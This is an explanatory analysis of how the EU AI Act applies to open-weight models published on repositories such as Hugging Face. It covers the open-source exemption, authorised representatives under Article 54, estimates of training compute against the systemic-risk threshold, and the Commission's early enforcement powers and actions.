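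*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, by Hugging Face and its partners, quotes recital 18, under which providing free and open-source software that its manufacturers do not monetise "should not be considered to be a commercial activity". This directly helps people who publish their own software. Under another recital, which mainly helps platforms, hosting products on open repositories does not in itself make them available on the market.

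The AI Act has no equivalent of recital 18. Its recital 103 does mention repositories: "making AI components available through open repositories should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that this sentence belongs to a passage on who may use the open-source exemptions. Under that passage, developers who charge for a component or otherwise monetise it should not benefit from the exemptions.

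The sentence therefore protects the Leuven group from losing the open-source exemption merely because it used Hugging Face. It does not establish that the group is outside the Act, because an upload can be commercial without being monetised, as the Lyon company's free upload shows.

Hugging Face and its partners suggest that the Cyber Resilience Act may point to a similar approach under the AI Act, but accept that it is probably not binding there. The comparison supports the view that an EU legislature using these definitions need not treat every free upload as commercial. But the rule in recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act cannot simply be transferred. The AI Act's open-source exemption covers only unmonetised models, and the rule would leave it with little to apply to.

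The AI Act lacks such a recital, but Parliament and Council may have left the question to the established case-by-case test, so the omission does not show that the Act treats all open releases as commercial. That test can exclude hobbyists and one-off research releases while still covering a company that publishes weights to promote its business.

### How uploaders refer to the Act

Uploaders have said little in public about how they interpret these rules. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a University of Passau study, searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act. It covered public repositories of models, datasets and "Spaces" (hosted applications and demonstrations) created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The researchers searched repository cards (descriptive pages),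 discussions and the notes that accompany file changes.

Two people independently classified every match and then resolved their disagreements. They discarded hundreds of false matches, many caused by the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language. Of more than 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.033%) referred to the Act. The share was slightly higher for models alone, at 1,012 of about two million cards (0.05%). Most references were short statements that the repository complied or that somebody else was responsible for compliance.

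Owners claimed in only nine cards that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Some relied on the Act's definitions, while others noted that no authority could certify their compliance. The study does not report how many argued that they were not engaged in a commercial activity, so it cannot show whether researchers and hobbyists rely on that argument.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's guidelines and does not appear in the Act. The Commission calls it "not an absolute rule". One owner cited it as the Act's threshold to explain why a model was not general-purpose. That conclusion may be right, but training compute alone could not establish it.

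Stability AI, the company behind the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, said in one discussion that it had "officially deprecated" them to tidy up its range of models and to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. This is some evidence that the Act can influence which open models remain available. But it provides little evidence about whether the Act deters university researchers, because Stability AI is a company and also gave another reason.

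Mojica-Hanke and colleagues caution that a card's failure to mention the Act does not imply non-compliance, but they also call for immediate action to close the gap between published resources and documented compliance. The size of that gap is unknown. Many of the 4.2 million cards describe datasets, applications or narrow models that carry no duties under Chapter V, and many uploaders may not be providers. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers who already have duties can publish their training summary on their own website, or on the card without naming the Act, and the search would have missed a summary published either way.

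## When an uploader outside the EU needs an authorised representative

Unlike the Lyon company, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative under Article 54. The representative is a person or firm established in the EU that deals with the authorities about the model. Without one, the Commission might have nobody in the EU to contact about a model whose developer is in Boston or Shenzhen.

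### What Article 54 requires

The provider appoints the representative in a written mandate, before it places the model on the Union market. The mandate must empower the representative to:

1. check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55;
2. keep the provider's contact details and a copy of the documentation, which must stay available to the authorities for ten years after the model was placed on the market;
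3. give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to verify compliance;
4. cooperate with the authorities in any action they take on the model, including when it is part of an AI system on the EU market.

The authorities may address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. The representative can also file documents for the provider, such as incident reports, through the secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

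If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The provider then has no representative while its model is still on the market, and Article 54 provides no grace period for finding a new one.

A company can wait to open its API to European customers until it has appointed a representative, but a public repository normally makes the files available everywhere at once. If the upload itself places the model on the market, as the Commission thinks, the company must sign the representative's mandate before the files go public. Appointing a representative a week later would be too late, even if nobody in the EU had downloaded the model by then.

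Article 54 requires a representative only for models placed on the Union market, but it does not define placing on the market. Whether a company outside the EU must appoint a representative therefore also depends on how the disputes about targeting and commercial activity are resolved.

Appointing a representative on time is hardest for a developer whose model reaches the EU only inside another firm's app. The Commission would usually treat the developer as the model's provider from the app's launch, so the developer should have appointed a representative before then, even though it may not have known about the launch.

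### Three uploads compared

Suppose three companies outside the EU each place a general-purpose model on the EU market by uploading it to Hugging Face. A company in Bengaluru uses a standard open-source licence, and its model has no systemic risk. A Boston company's licence restricts who may use its model. A company in Shenzhen uses an open-source licence, but its training run exceeded the systemic-risk threshold.

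| Duty | Bengaluru | Boston | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### The open licence without systemic risk

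Under Article 54(6), the Bengaluru company does not have to appoint a representative if it meets the conditions of the open-source exemption. The first condition is that the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that withholds any of these rights is not open-source. An open-source licence may still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. Apache 2.0, which Tencent chose for the full version of Hy3, satisfies this condition.

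The company must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Under paragraph 92 of the guidelines, the information on use must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. A repository that contains only a weights file would not meet these requirements, whatever its licence.

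The guidelines add that the company must not monetise the model. This condition is less secure than the other two, because it comes from recital 103 and does not appear in Article 53(2) or 54(6). A provider could argue before the Court that a model with a genuinely free licence qualifies whatever its business model. The European Commission would find monetisation if, for example:

- academic use is free but commercial or large-scale use costs money;
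- users must buy support or maintenance to get access;
- the model is available only on the developer's own site, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements;
- people must hand over personal data to get the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it.

The last example could cover a download form that collects email addresses for a sales team. The optional paid services that the Commission accepts may include premium versions of the model.

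Companies covered by the exemption still need a copyright policy and a training summary. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the policy must cover how the company detects and respects rights holders' objections to the use of their works for text and data mining. An open licence does not replace either document because, as the guidelines explain, it reveals little about the training data or copyright compliance.

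The duty to cooperate with the Commission also remains. Without a representative, the Commission has to write to Bengaluru directly.

### The licence with a user limit or an EU exclusion

The Boston company might copy the licence for Meta's Llama 4, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to get separate permission from Meta. Paragraph 83 of the guidelines lists such limits among the terms that disqualify a licence. If the company also charges these larger users, it fails the monetisation condition too. A user limit doesn't keep the model off the EU market, so the company must provide all the ordinary documents and needs a representative before it uploads the model.

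Alternatively, the company might bar EU users, as Tencent does for HunyuanImage 3.0. Such a licence is not open-source in the Commission's sense either, because paragraph 79 describes access as a right of "anyone interested". It allows safety checks on users, but not ones that discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Paragraph 84 allows safety restrictions on particular uses if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on every use by everyone in the EU would be hard to defend on that basis.

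If the exclusion keeps the model off the EU market, the company has no obligations under Chapter V and does not need the exemption. If the exclusion fails, perhaps because other firms remain free to sell products containing the model in the EU, the model is on the market and the exemption does not apply. The company must then prepare the same documents as under the user limit, and should already have appointed a representative. A developer that relied on its licence has probably done neither.

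### The open model above the systemic-risk threshold

The Shenzhen company's licence meets the same conditions as the one in Bengaluru, but the exemption is unavailable because the company's model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument for adjusting details of a law, but does not appear to have done so. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, still gave the threshold as 10^25 in August 2026.

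A company can estimate its training compute with a standard approximation, which the guidelines give in paragraph 132:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes. The formula multiplies by six because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The guidelines give this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large open models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the number of active parameters gives a better estimate, because the guidelines' more general method counts the operations the model actually performs.

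Suppose the Shenzhen model has 30 billion active parameters. With 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a quarter of the threshold. The model would exceed the threshold at about 56 trillion tokens, and training it on 60 trillion would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

Which parameter count is used can decide the outcome. If the same model has 600 billion parameters in total, using that number in the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP even for the 15-trillion-token run. Parameter count alone doesn't show whether a model reaches the threshold. A dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would come to only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, although 虎嗅网's article equates the threshold with roughly that size.

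The formula can also understate the total. Cumulative compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the company has not made public, even data it later discarded. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the company distilled its own. The European Commission accepts estimates the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A company whose formula gives 9 × 10^24 should therefore carefully track any other compute that counts toward the total.

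A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, this deadline may fall months before the upload. The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not match the most advanced models. That comparison changes as the field advances, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Shenzhen company's model is 8% over, so the company might have a good case if newer models are clearly more capable. Safety measures do not help its case, since the Commission treats them as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

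Submitting these arguments does not suspend any duties, so the company needs to appoint a representative before uploading if the Commission has not yet decided. If the company waits and the Commission agrees with it, the open-source exemption becomes available and the company can publish without a representative.

The Bengaluru company could still lose its exemption, because the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The new duties would begin when the company learned of the decision. Article 54 requires a provider to appoint a representative before placing its model on the market, but the company's model would already be there. Presumably the company would have to appoint one promptly.

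### What the Commission can do if there is no representative

The Commission can still act against a provider that has no authorised representative. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Those measures expressly include steps to comply with Article 54, so the Commission could ask the Boston company to appoint a representative. It can also ask a provider to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model.

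Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is itself punishable.

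Waiting for an infringement to lapse may also take a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules with a five-year limitation period. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years.

EU courts can enforce a fine against money or property in the EU, but a company with neither there may ignore the fine unless a foreign court is willing to help. The Commission has more leverage over a developer that also sells API access to European customers.

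#### Recalling published weights

In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company that runs a model on its own servers can comply by switching off access for EU customers.

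The developer of an open model can delete its repository but not the copies on other people's computers. Some of those people will have compressed or fine-tuned the model and posted the result elsewhere. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so the developer cannot cancel them for users who follow the terms. Article 93 is aimed at providers, and most people who re-upload the files are not providers.

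The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Under Article 3, recalling a system means getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. For weights, this might require only removing the official files and asking known users to stop using them.

Even that could be costly for European companies. 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens builds Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. Such a company would have to decide whether to replace a model that still worked on its own machines. The Commission can therefore achieve most with open weights before the upload, when it can still persuade a developer to change or delay the release.

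### Enforcement so far

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and concludes from them that the Office expects providers to have already appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, acts as a representative for model providers, so it has seen the process first-hand but also has an interest in stressing the duty to appoint one.

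Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary, received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, so open-weight developers may be among them.

The later requests that became public went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

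The Commission may learn through complaints that an uploader has no representative. Companies that build on a model can now report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through a dedicated channel, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A firm in Milan that cannot get documentation from the Boston company could use that channel.

As of early December 2026, no open-weight developer outside the EU appears to have publicly named its representative under Article 54, and there is no public record of action against any such developer for failing to appoint one. Some may well have appointed a representative without announcing it. Article 54 requires the representative to show the mandate to the AI Office on request but does not require anyone to publish it.
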